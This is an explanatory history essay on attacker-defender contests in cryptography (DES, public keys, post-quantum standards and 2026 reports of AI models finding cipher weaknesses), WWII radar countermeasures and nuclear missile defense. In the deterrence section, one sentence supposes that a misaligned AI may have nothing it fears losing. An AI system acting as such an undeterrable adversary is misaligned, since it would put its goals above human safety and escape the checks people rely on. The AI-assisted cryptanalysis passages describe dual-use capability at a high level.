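Outsiders distrusted DES's 56-bit key and its S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search all the keys in about a day, and an intelligence agency could afford such a machine. IBM would not explain how it had chosen the numbers in the S-boxes, and some people suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in them.

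In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encipher many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks at how the ciphertexts differ. Some output differences turn up more often than they would in an ideal cipher, where all would be equally likely. These patterns depend on the key bits used in each round, so the attacker can work out which keys fit.

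The attack broke several other ciphers. Eight chosen messages were enough to break the original four-round version of FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had published in 1987. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir's best attack on it needed 2⁴⁷ chosen blocks of text, more than a petabyte of data. They also found that even small changes to the S-boxes could make DES much weaker.

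Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. The NSA already knew of the attack. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. It worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

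So for about sixteen years DES protected its users from an attack they had never heard of, while designers elsewhere published ciphers that the NSA could presumably break. The suspicion about the key length was better founded. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War*, the NSA's declassified history by Thomas Johnson, the agency wanted a 48-bit key and settled for 56, and it worked with IBM to strengthen DES against everything except brute force. That remaining weakness would have suited an agency with a very large budget for computers. By 1998 a civil liberties group could exploit it too, when a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key in 56 hours.

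The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the bureau's successor, chose AES much more openly. It invited anyone to submit a design in 1997, announced fifteen candidates in August 1998, and let their designers attack one another's work for a little over two years. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the winner.

### Public keys

Two people using a cipher like DES or AES need the same key, so they have to share it secretly before they can exchange encrypted messages. Enigma operators carried printed lists of keys. A bank can send keys by courier to a few dozen branches, but an online shop could not do that for every customer.

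Diffie and Hellman solved this problem in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Two people, Alice and Bob, agree in public on a prime number and a base, say 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 3, calculates 5³, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10. Bob secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. Alice then raises Bob's 17 to the power 3, and Bob raises Alice's 10 to the power 7. Both results leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17 but needs one of the secret powers to calculate the key. Finding one is easy with numbers this small, but nobody has published a practical method for a prime hundreds of digits long.

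A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, which lets Bob publish a key that anyone can use to send him messages only he can read. Its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Three men at GCHQ had already invented both systems. James Ellis had the basic idea in 1970, Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange soon afterwards. GCHQ kept the systems secret until 1997 and made little use of them.

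Public-key ciphers are more vulnerable than AES to mathematical discoveries. Each depends on one well-defined problem, and a discovery about that problem can weaken every system built on it. In 1977 the inventors of RSA challenged readers of *Scientific American* to factor a 129-digit number, which Rivest estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 online volunteers did it in eight months, finishing in 1994. Computers had become faster, but much of the improvement came from better factoring methods. RSA keys now usually have 2,048 bits or more, and NIST rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as only about as strong as a 128-bit AES key.

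### The export disputes of the 1990s

American law classed strong ciphers as munitions, and software companies could generally sell abroad only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. The foundation's machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds. In 1995, before the machine existed, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used borrowed workstations to break a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

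The government imposed the controls because the NSA would lose intelligence and the FBI would lose wiretaps if everyone used strong ciphers. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key and leave a copy of each chip's key with the government. Few people bought phones with the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the government's access by forging a 16-bit checksum, which took around 65,000 tries.

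The controls were also hard to enforce because people could copy the software. Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish a cipher, and federal courts in California agreed that source code was a form of speech. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

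American companies had argued that foreign competitors would sell the strong ciphers instead. The controls, meant to keep a defensive technology from adversaries, also weakened America's own defenses. Software makers left the old export modes in their programs, and in 2015, fifteen years after the controls ended, researchers showed that an attacker could trick many modern browsers and websites into using those modes.

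Codebreaking agencies continued their work by finding other ways around strong ciphers, such as stealing keys, exploiting software flaws and tampering with products. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments. Like the Germans with Enigma, most of those customers went on trusting their machines for decades.

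### Post-quantum standards and AI codebreakers

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a large quantum computer could quickly factor numbers and recover the secret powers in Diffie and Hellman's exchange. Nobody has yet built one large enough. Such a computer would threaten AES much less, because the best known quantum search only halves a key's effective length, which would still leave a 256-bit key out of reach.

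Replacing the public-key systems takes years, so codemakers started early. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to be secure against quantum computers. The algorithms run on ordinary computers. NIST invited designs in 2016, and once again cryptographers attacked each other's entries. In 2022 the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a leading candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given point is easy on paper in two dimensions but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds.

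Researchers began using AI models for this work in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. The model worked on this attack for about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an existing attack on a seven-round version of AES-128. Neither affected any system in use, because HAWK was still a candidate and the full AES-128 has ten rounds.

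The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such results differ in how easily others can check them. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. A small theoretical speedup against AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof of it, but human experts still have to check that the theorem matches the claimed speedup.

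Green also argued, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, that a new ability to break ciphers could hardly have come at a better time than the middle of a transition to new ones. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so the attack wasted only the work done on the scheme.

The next result concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards that people had already begun to install. On 16 November Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers a set of results about lattices, which it published two weeks later. By then, false rumors that AI had broken RSA were circulating online, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The main result was a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that both standards use. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that the work grows far more slowly with one measure of the lattice's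 size than it would under brute force.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found no practical threat. At the sizes in use, the new attack is much slower than the old ones. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The speedup also applies to enlarging each component of the lattice, whereas the standards gain strength by adding more components. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. But the group expected the attack to improve, and it mentioned separate, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

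### The December 2026 findings

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. According to the notice, which Tsai (2026) quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to move faster.

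Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the source in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had reported them to the US government and would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

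The companies did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, a newer form of public-key cryptography. But Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance did not describe any algorithm as broken and suggested larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend that if it thought an attack on RSA at that size was close. Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the discovery.

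In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts consulted on 3 December saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is compatible with what the companies said two days later, because a cipher can have a real weakness that no one can yet exploit. If someone found a way to break a 128-bit cipher in 2¹¹⁰ steps, for example, cryptographers would be alarmed, but the 1998 machine would still need hundreds of trillions of years to do it.

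Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, gave the only other official confirmation. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He expected the discovery to remain a matter for national security agencies, not criminals. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse warned organizations not to treat it as optional.

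*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December (VandeHei, 2026; copied to the forum LessWrong by interstice, 2026), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been discussing the subject privately with the government since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it was unclear whether all of them did. This account is more worrying than the official statements but does not contradict them.

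The defenders are in a better position than most in earlier cases because the replacement existed before the attack. NIST had published its standards more than two years earlier, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. The rest is mostly older equipment and large organizations, which will take longer. A presidential order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, so a defense that arrives in 2030 may be too late for a secret that must last twenty years.

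It is harder to judge whether secrecy will help. It gives defenders time to move, and publishing the methods now would help attackers first. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the warnings left even specialists unsure how serious the problem was, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The secret also may not last long. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about sixteen years, but few people outside governments studied ciphers then. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and others are training similar models. The companies' statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

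The new standards could have undiscovered weaknesses. If most of the internet moves to structured lattices, a single discovery about them could cause a correlated failure, in which many defenses fail together because they share a weakness. CIRG therefore recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, and systems that let their owners replace a scheme quickly. It also asked NIST to standardize more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

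Green allowed for a worse possibility, that AI might undermine all the hard problems behind public-key cryptography. Theorists call such a world Minicrypt. Ciphers like AES would still work there, and long keys would be as easy to use as ever, but people would again have to share a secret key before they could communicate privately.

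## Radar and its countermeasures, 1935 to 1945 and after

Radar began as a defensive technology. By 1940 Britain and Germany both had stations that could detect aircraft far beyond the range of sight and hearing, and for the rest of the war German radar guided guns, searchlights and fighters toward British night bombers. The British responded with jamming, false echoes and radar sets of their own. A radar operator whose screen filled with false echoes knew within minutes that something was wrong, unlike a navy whose cipher had been broken. Each side therefore began working on a countermeasure almost at once, and most advantages lasted only months.

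The British bombers are the attackers here and the German air defenses are the defenders. The share of bombers that failed to return from a raid roughly measures which side was ahead. O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* cites Royal Air Force (RAF) studies concluding that a loss rate of 5% over three months would reduce a bomber force's effectiveness to an unacceptable level, and that a rate of 7% would make it ineffective. At a constant 5%, about one crew in five would complete a normal tour of 30 operations, and at 7% about one in nine.

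### How radar finds an aircraft

A radar set measures distance by timing the echo of a short radio pulse. The pulse travels out and back at about 300,000 km per second, so the distance to the target is half the delay multiplied by that speed. An echo that arrives after a thousandth of a second comes from 150 km away. If the set sends its waves in a narrow beam, the operator can also find the target's direction, because the echo is strongest when the antenna points straight at the target.

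In February 1935 the British engineer Robert Watson-Watt showed that a receiver could detect a BBC transmitter's signal reflected off a bomber flying nearby. By the start of the war Britain had about twenty radar stations, called Chain Home, along its south and east coasts. They could detect high-flying aircraft more than 100 miles away. The stations used radio waves too long to form a narrow beam, so each one transmitted over a wide area in front of it, and operators worked out an aircraft's direction and height by comparing the signals in different antennas.

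The stations telephoned their readings to a filter room, where staff reconciled conflicting reports and plotted the results on a large map. Controllers then radioed courses to the fighters. In the summer of 1940 this let the RAF keep its fighters on the ground until it needed them, instead of wasting fuel and pilots on constant patrols.

Germany had better radar sets but had done less to connect them to its fighters. Its Freya radar could detect aircraft 75 miles away but could not measure their height. Its Würzburg radar reached only about 25 miles but measured both position and height precisely enough to aim guns and searchlights. Early in the war, Freya helped German fighters intercept British daylight raids on naval targets, and some raids lost half their aircraft. The British did not know Freya existed. In April 1940 they switched to bombing Germany at night, when fighter pilots would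 have trouble seeing the bombers.

### The German night defenses

From July 1940 Josef Kammhuber built up Germany's night fighter force. Early on, he sent fighters to Britain to catch bombers near their own airfields, and they destroyed almost 100 aircraft in a year. But Hitler stopped the flights in October 1941 because he wanted German civilians to see the bombers fall.

Kammhuber's main system, Himmelbett ("four-poster bed"), divided the approaches to Germany into boxes about 20 miles wide. A Freya gave the first warning. One Würzburg then tracked a single bomber while another tracked a single German fighter. A plotting table showed both positions to a controller, who directed the fighter by radio until its pilot could see the bomber. From February 1942 some fighters also carried a small radar, Lichtenstein, for the last part of the chase. British losses rose from 2.5% to an average of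 3.7% that spring.

Each box could handle only one interception at a time, which was enough while bombers crossed the line separately. In March 1942 the RAF began to use Gee, a radio aid that let navigators fix their position from signals sent from Britain. Crews could now fly close together through a single box, in what the RAF called a bomber stream. On 30 May 1942 about a thousand bombers attacked Cologne in 150 minutes, whereas earlier raids had taken more than seven hours. The first wave lost 4.8% of its aircraft, the second 4.1% and the third 1.9%, which suggests that the defenders could not keep up.

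By August the Germans had partly jammed Gee, and they kept adding radars. Losses for the rest of the year averaged 4.5%. In December the RAF began jamming too. Mandrel transmitters drowned out Freya's echoes with noise, and a device called Tinsel broadcast the roar of a bomber's engine on the frequencies that German controllers used. The Germans took a long time to move Freya to other frequencies. According to *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian air force's official history, they easily overcame Tinsel by strengthening the controllers' signal.

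### Window and the decision to withhold it

The British already had a much simpler countermeasure, strips of paper-backed aluminum foil code-named Window. When a radio wave hits a metal strip, it makes current flow back and forth along the strip, and the current sends out waves of its own. The effect is strongest when the strip is half a wavelength long. Würzburg's wavelength was 53.5 cm, so the British cut the strips to about 27 cm. Lichtenstein's wavelength of 61 cm was close enough for the same strips to work. A bomber dropping bundles of foil left a trail of slowly falling clouds, each of which looked on a radar screen like another bomber.

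British scientists had suggested something like Window, foil dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, in 1937, and by early 1942 they had worked out how to use it. The British official history, Webster and Frankland's *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961), describes the sixteen months of hesitation that followed. The chiefs of staff approved Window in April 1942 but changed their minds when Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the foil would affect radar in aircraft as well as on the ground. If the Germans copied it, British night fighters might be unable to defend London.

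So many people in the RAF were already talking about the secret of Window that it inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. In October 1942 British intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle, which removed one of the main reasons for withholding it. But the head of Fighter Command still worried about its effect on his radar, and Bomber Command, which had the most to gain, did not push for it. When the RAF's leaders finally recommended Window in April 1943, they learned that factories were making too little of it, in the wrong size. The chiefs of staff then postponed it again, until after the invasion of Sicily.

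By that summer Germany had far fewer bombers to protect than Britain. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany apparently lost 27. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, used slightly different figures to estimate that Window would have saved about 230 British bombers and 16 German ones in that period. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for protecting civilians from air raids, still objected at the final meeting on 15 July. Churchill said he would take responsibility for the decision himself, and Morrison gave way.

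The fear of imitation made sense in 1940, when German bombers were the greater threat, but it was out of date by 1943. Webster and Frankland call the delay one of the German bomber force's last achievements, since the force was by then too weak to carry out the retaliation the British feared.

Germany had tested the same idea under the name Düppel and held it back for the same reason. Hermann Göring, the commander of the German air force, saw the results in 1942. According to O'Dell, he was so alarmed that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. German engineers therefore had no defense ready against the foil. The British also kept their foil secret, but they let their engineers modify British radars to withstand it before Churchill approved its use. German bombers started dropping foil over Britain in October 1943, but there were not many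 of them, and British fighters often found them anyway.

### Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg with orders to drop a bundle of Window every minute as they approached and left the target area. O'Dell puts the total at 92 million strips, which produced as many echoes as 11,000 bombers. German searchlights swung aimlessly and the guns fired badly. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of an RAF history, quotes a German controller who complained that he could not follow the bombers because they were "very cunning."

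The RAF lost only 12 bombers, or 1.5% of the force. It had lost 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier. One raid is a weak basis for comparison, but losses were also high in the last six heavy attacks on the city before Window, averaging 6.1%. Webster and Frankland reproduce an official wartime estimate that Window saved 78 aircraft that night. The loss rates in the estimate imply a saving of about 36, which is still three times the number the RAF lost.

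The RAF attacked Hamburg three more times by 3 August. The four raids killed about 40,000 people, most of them in a firestorm on the second night. British losses rose over the last three raids, from 2.2% to 3.6% and then 4.1%. Violent thunderstorms probably caused some of the losses on the final raid, but the Germans were also adapting. By the second raid, their controllers had mostly stopped trying to direct individual fighters and were broadcasting a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream.

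### The German recovery

Window hid individual aircraft, but the long cloud of foil showed roughly where the bomber stream was. The Germans based two new tactics on this.

In the first, Wild Boar, pilots of single-seat fighters waited over the target and looked for bombers against the light of searchlights and fires, so they did not need radar. Some crews of larger fighters also joined, and one radar operator quoted in *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* said his set played no part in shooting down the two bombers his crew claimed over Berlin that August. But the single-seat fighters had no equipment for flying blind, and many crashed on landing. A pilot who could not find a gap in the clouds had to bail out.

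The second tactic, Tame Boar, lasted longer. Controllers used the running commentary to guide twin-engined fighters into the bomber stream, where the crews searched for targets themselves and could stay with the stream for much of its route. On 17 August the RAF lost 40 of the 597 bombers it sent to the rocket research station at Peenemünde, although bright moonlight also helped the German pilots. Two weeks later it lost 7.6% of the bombers it sent to Berlin. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, broke off his attacks on Berlin after three raids and turned to closer cities, but these soon became dangerous too. Worrall, in *'Bumps along "The Berlin Road"'*, reports losses of 3.7% on a raid against Hanover on 22 September and 5.6% when the bombers went back five nights later.

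The Germans had largely recovered within about two months of Hamburg, mainly by using their existing equipment differently. In the autumn Josef Schmid replaced Kammhuber and moved control of the fighters from the separate boxes to a few large command posts.

New equipment took longer. One approach was to distinguish bombers from foil by their speed. An aircraft flying toward a radar raises the frequency of the echo through the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. The change in frequency is twice the aircraft's speed divided by the wavelength. For a bomber approaching a Würzburg at 100 meters per second, the change is about 374 hertz (cycles per second), compared with about 37 hertz for foil drifting on a wind of 10 meters per second.

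The Germans began fitting Doppler devices to their Würzburgs soon after Hamburg. One of the better versions accepted only echoes shifted by 200 to 700 hertz, the range produced by objects approaching at roughly 190 to 670 km/h. It could miss an aircraft flying across the beam, which produces almost no shift because it moves neither toward the radar nor away from it. Production was also slow, and in January 1945 the air force had about 1,000 of this version on order and no more than 50 in use.

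The Germans also changed the wavelength. SN-2, a new radar for night fighters, used waves more than 3 meters long, and 27 cm strips were much too short to reflect them well. Most German night fighters had SN-2 by early 1944, so the German response took about six months, measured by equipment rather than tactics.

Meanwhile the British attacked the running commentary by having German speakers in England broadcast false orders to the fighters, a technique called Corona. They first used it during a raid on Kassel in October 1943. When the German controller began to curse that night, the speaker in England said that the Englishman was now swearing, and the controller insisted that he was the one swearing. The broadcasts caused confusion, but the falling bombs showed the Germans where the target was, and they shot down 43 of the 569 bombers.

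Decoy raids worked better when the decoy was far from the real target. In January 1944 a few fast Mosquito bombers dropped flares and bombs on Berlin, and most of the German fighters went there while the main force attacked Stettin, about 80 miles away. The RAF lost 15 of 358 bombers on that raid, its lowest loss rate of the month.

### Radar that gave its users away

The bombers carried more and more radar. H2S, first used in January 1943, sent waves downward and gave the navigator a rough map of rivers, coastlines and towns. Monica sent waves backward and beeped when an aircraft came up from behind. Its warnings were little use in a crowded stream, where the aircraft behind was usually another British bomber. Bombers also carried identification sets, whose signals showed British radar operators that the aircraft were friendly.

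All of these devices sent out radio waves that anyone with a suitable receiver could detect. An enemy can often detect a radar from much farther away than the radar can detect the enemy, because the radar's signal has to travel to the target and back, and weakens in both directions. Doubling the distance cuts the returning echo to a sixteenth of its strength, but cuts a one-way signal only to a quarter.

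The Germans recovered an H2S set from a bomber that came down near Rotterdam a few days after the radar was first used. From November 1943 some night fighters carried a receiver called Naxos, which could pick up H2S from as far as 60 miles away. Another receiver, Flensburg, homed on Monica, a device meant to protect bombers from fighters. Ground stations also tracked bombers by their radar signals, and at least once they were following a bomber stream when it was only 40 miles from the British coast. Schmid called H2S the most reliable basis for plotting the bombers' course.

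The British had used the idea first. In June 1943 they began sending out Beaufighter night fighters with a receiver called Serrate, which homed on Lichtenstein. O'Dell credits them with 23 German fighters within weeks. Webster and Frankland give much less impressive figures, which seem more reliable because they come from Fighter Command's own analysis. In almost three months the Beaufighters made about 1,180 contacts, but these led to only 20 combats and 13 claimed victories because the Beaufighter was too slow to catch the aircraft it detected.

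British crews did not know about SN-2, Naxos or Flensburg, and many left H2S on for the whole flight because it was useful. Bomber Command lost 1,047 aircraft, or 5.2% of those it sent, on the 35 major raids of the Battle of Berlin, from November 1943 to March 1944. Harris had to withdraw the older types, about a third of his heavy bombers, from raids on Germany. In February 1944 Bomber Command lost 78 aircraft in a raid on Leipzig, nearly all of them to night fighters, and the RAF largely gave up its attacks on Berlin. Webster and Frankland conclude that the Germans had won the Battle of Berlin.

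The worst night came on 30 March 1944, when the RAF sent 795 bombers to Nuremberg and lost 95, or 11.9%. Better radar was only part of the reason. The night was also clear, the bombers left visible condensation trails, and the German controllers ignored a diversion over the North Sea.

Window still worked against most of the radars that aimed the guns. On 24 March, six days before the Nuremberg raid, strong winds had scattered both the foil and the bombers on the way to Berlin. Of the 72 aircraft lost that night, O'Dell attributes 50 to radar-guided guns, which normally shot down far fewer bombers than the fighters did. The German recovery depended on finding ways around Window, and only a small part of the defenses could detect bombers through it.

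### Why British losses fell in 1944

In April 1944 Bomber Command turned to targets in France and Belgium to prepare for the Allied invasion. The shorter flights gave the night fighters less time. On 13 July, an inexperienced German crew got lost and landed in Suffolk in a Junkers 88 carrying SN-2 and Flensburg. The British quickly worked out SN-2's frequency. They already had long folded strips of foil, made to simulate an invasion fleet on German coastal radar. They found that these also worked against SN-2, and the bombers were dropping them within days.

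The British also tested Flensburg against a Lancaster bomber with its Monica switched on, and found that it could detect the signal from 130 miles away. Harris had Monica removed from every bomber and restricted the use of H2S. These changes took little effort, but the RAF had flown with the problem for months before it had the evidence to act.

A specialist unit, 100 Group, flew jamming aircraft and sent Mosquito fighters to hunt German fighters. The Mosquitoes had a new device that triggered the German fighters' identification sets and homed on the replies. The Germans could defeat the device by switching the sets off, but then their controllers could no longer tell which echoes were their own aircraft. One jamming aircraft missed a signal cancelling a raid and flew on alone to the Ruhr, dropping foil, and the Germans mistook it for a force of 50 aircraft. Between August 1944 and January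 1945, the main night raids lost only 1.3% of their aircraft.

Historians have usually attributed this fall to Germany's shortage of fuel and its loss of territory. The fuel shortage cut pilot training, so new crews were less skilled. When the Allies captured France and Belgium, Germany lost the radar and listening stations that had given early warning of raids. O'Dell argues that electronic warfare was the main cause, and gives three pieces of evidence.

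In June 1945, after the German surrender, RAF bombers made 11 mock raids on the air defense network in Denmark, which was almost intact and run by experienced German operators. The operators could never tell a decoy raid from a real one, and in the most elaborate trial they lost track of the real force entirely. German night fighters could still do serious damage when jamming did not matter. On a very clear night in March 1945 they shot down 8.7% of the 277 Lancasters attacking Nuremberg, so they evidently had enough fuel to fly. Adolf Galland, who commanded Germany's fighters, wrote in January 1945 that his night fighters were achieving nothing because of jamming, and that all other reasons were secondary.

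The trials are good evidence that jamming could blind a network that had lost neither fuel nor territory. But they were held by day without German fighters, so they could not show how many bombers would have been shot down. In late 1943 German crews had often found the bomber stream with only a vague idea of where it was. The loss rate also depends on the number of bombers. Bomber Command had 515 crews available in January 1943 and 974 in March 1944, while the German night fighter force grew by only about a fifth in a similar period. If the same number of fighters shoot down the same number of bombers from a force twice as large, the loss rate halves even without jamming.

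The two explanations also fit together better than O'Dell allows. In 1943 Germany answered Window with new tactics within weeks and new radar within months. Webster and Frankland warned that such measures could neutralize the German fighters only partly, and perhaps only for a time, because the fighters remained and their crews could find new methods. In 1944 the Germans again had a promising reply, a radar called Jagdschloss, which gave controllers a view in every direction. The British were not yet jamming it, but the Germans never had enough sets. Electronic warfare probably accounts for much of the fall in losses, while the shortages and the lost territory help to explain why Germany did not recover a second time.

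### Air defense after 1945

The cycle continued after the war, but in peacetime each side could go years without learning whether its equipment still worked. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, the SA-6. Israeli aircraft had jammers that worked against older Soviet missiles but did not cover the SA-6's guidance signals. Pilots who flew low to avoid the missiles came within range of radar-guided guns. Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in under three weeks, roughly a quarter of its combat force. Israeli ground troops provided part of the remedy by crossing the Suez Canal and overrunning missile sites, which opened gaps for the aircraft.

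In June 1982 Israel attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries, many of them SA-6s, in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It sent in drones first, and when the Syrian crews switched on their radars to shoot at the drones, the Israelis located the radars and fired missiles that homed on the radar signals. They destroyed most of the batteries in a few hours without losing an aircraft. The Syrians had made the attack easier by leaving the batteries in the same places for long periods. Over the next few days the Israelis shot down about 80 Syrian fighters while jamming the pilots' radio links to their controllers. A crew can protect its radar from homing missiles by switching it off, but the radar then can't guide the crew's own missiles.

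Foil, now usually called chaff, is also still in use. Modern radars use the Doppler effect to filter out much of it, because air quickly slows the lightweight strips. In space there is no air to slow them, so chaff and decoys keep pace with the warhead they are hiding.

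## Nuclear missiles and missile defense, 1945 to 2026

No country can stop a large nuclear missile attack, partly because decoys can keep pace with a warhead in space. The United States and the Soviet Union both had good rockets, radar and computers, and spent decades trying to use them to shoot down each other's missiles. Neither got much further than a defense against small attacks, and each relied instead on having enough nuclear weapons to strike back.

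A defense against nuclear weapons has to stop a much larger share of an attack than the German night fighters did. The RAF thought losing 5% of its bombers on each raid would eventually ruin the force. A nuclear attacker could lose 95% of its warheads and still do more damage in an hour than the RAF did in the whole war. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) says that a single warhead exploding over a large American city could kill a million people.

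### Retaliation in kind

For four years after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, which its scientists had built with help from spies in the American program. The test ended the American monopoly. The Soviet Union could now threaten to retaliate for an attack, at first against American allies and later against the United States itself, although the bomb could not shield Soviet cities.

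Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. The attacker must believe that the victim will still have weapons after the first strike, will know who launched it, and will be willing to respond. Both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines so that no first strike could destroy them all. The attacker must also have something it fears losing, which may not be true of a misaligned AI.

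Deterrence is a substitute for defense because it leaves the attacker's weapons in working order. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is partly due to luck. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. More than eighty-one years after Hiroshima, there is still no adequate defense against nuclear missiles.

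Deterrence can also make a defense look like preparation for an attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival destroys 950 of them in a surprise strike. The rival's defenses might stop the remaining 50, even if they would be hopeless against all 1,000. A country that fears a first strike therefore has a reason to build more missiles when its rival builds defenses. China has been building several hundred new silos, and the American Physical Society thinks it is doing so for this reason, since planned American interceptors could outnumber the Chinese missiles that survived a first strike.

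### Three chances to intercept a missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,500 km. One launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. An ICBM's flight has three phases, and the defender faces a different problem in each.

Defenders have very little time to attack a missile during the boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. The phase is otherwise appealing because the exhaust is bright and the warheads and decoys are still on board. Sensors need about 45 seconds to detect a solid-fuel missile and estimate its course. To protect Boston from North Korea's Hwasong-18, an interceptor would have to hit the missile within 145 seconds of launch, which leaves about 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight. Even an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km per second would cover less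 than 500 km in that time, since it has to accelerate first. The physicists found no safe position at sea or in the air from which such an interceptor could arrive in time if North Korea launched from near its border with China.

Attackers can make interception harder by launching several missiles at once, or by building missiles that burn out sooner or change direction. Even a successful interception could leave the warhead intact, and the warhead would then fall short of its target and might explode in China, Russia or Canada.

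The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop and lasts 20 to 30 minutes. The warhead coasts through space on a predictable path, so the defender may have time for several shots. Modern American interceptors carry a kill vehicle, a small craft with its own sensors and thrusters that destroys the warhead by colliding with it.

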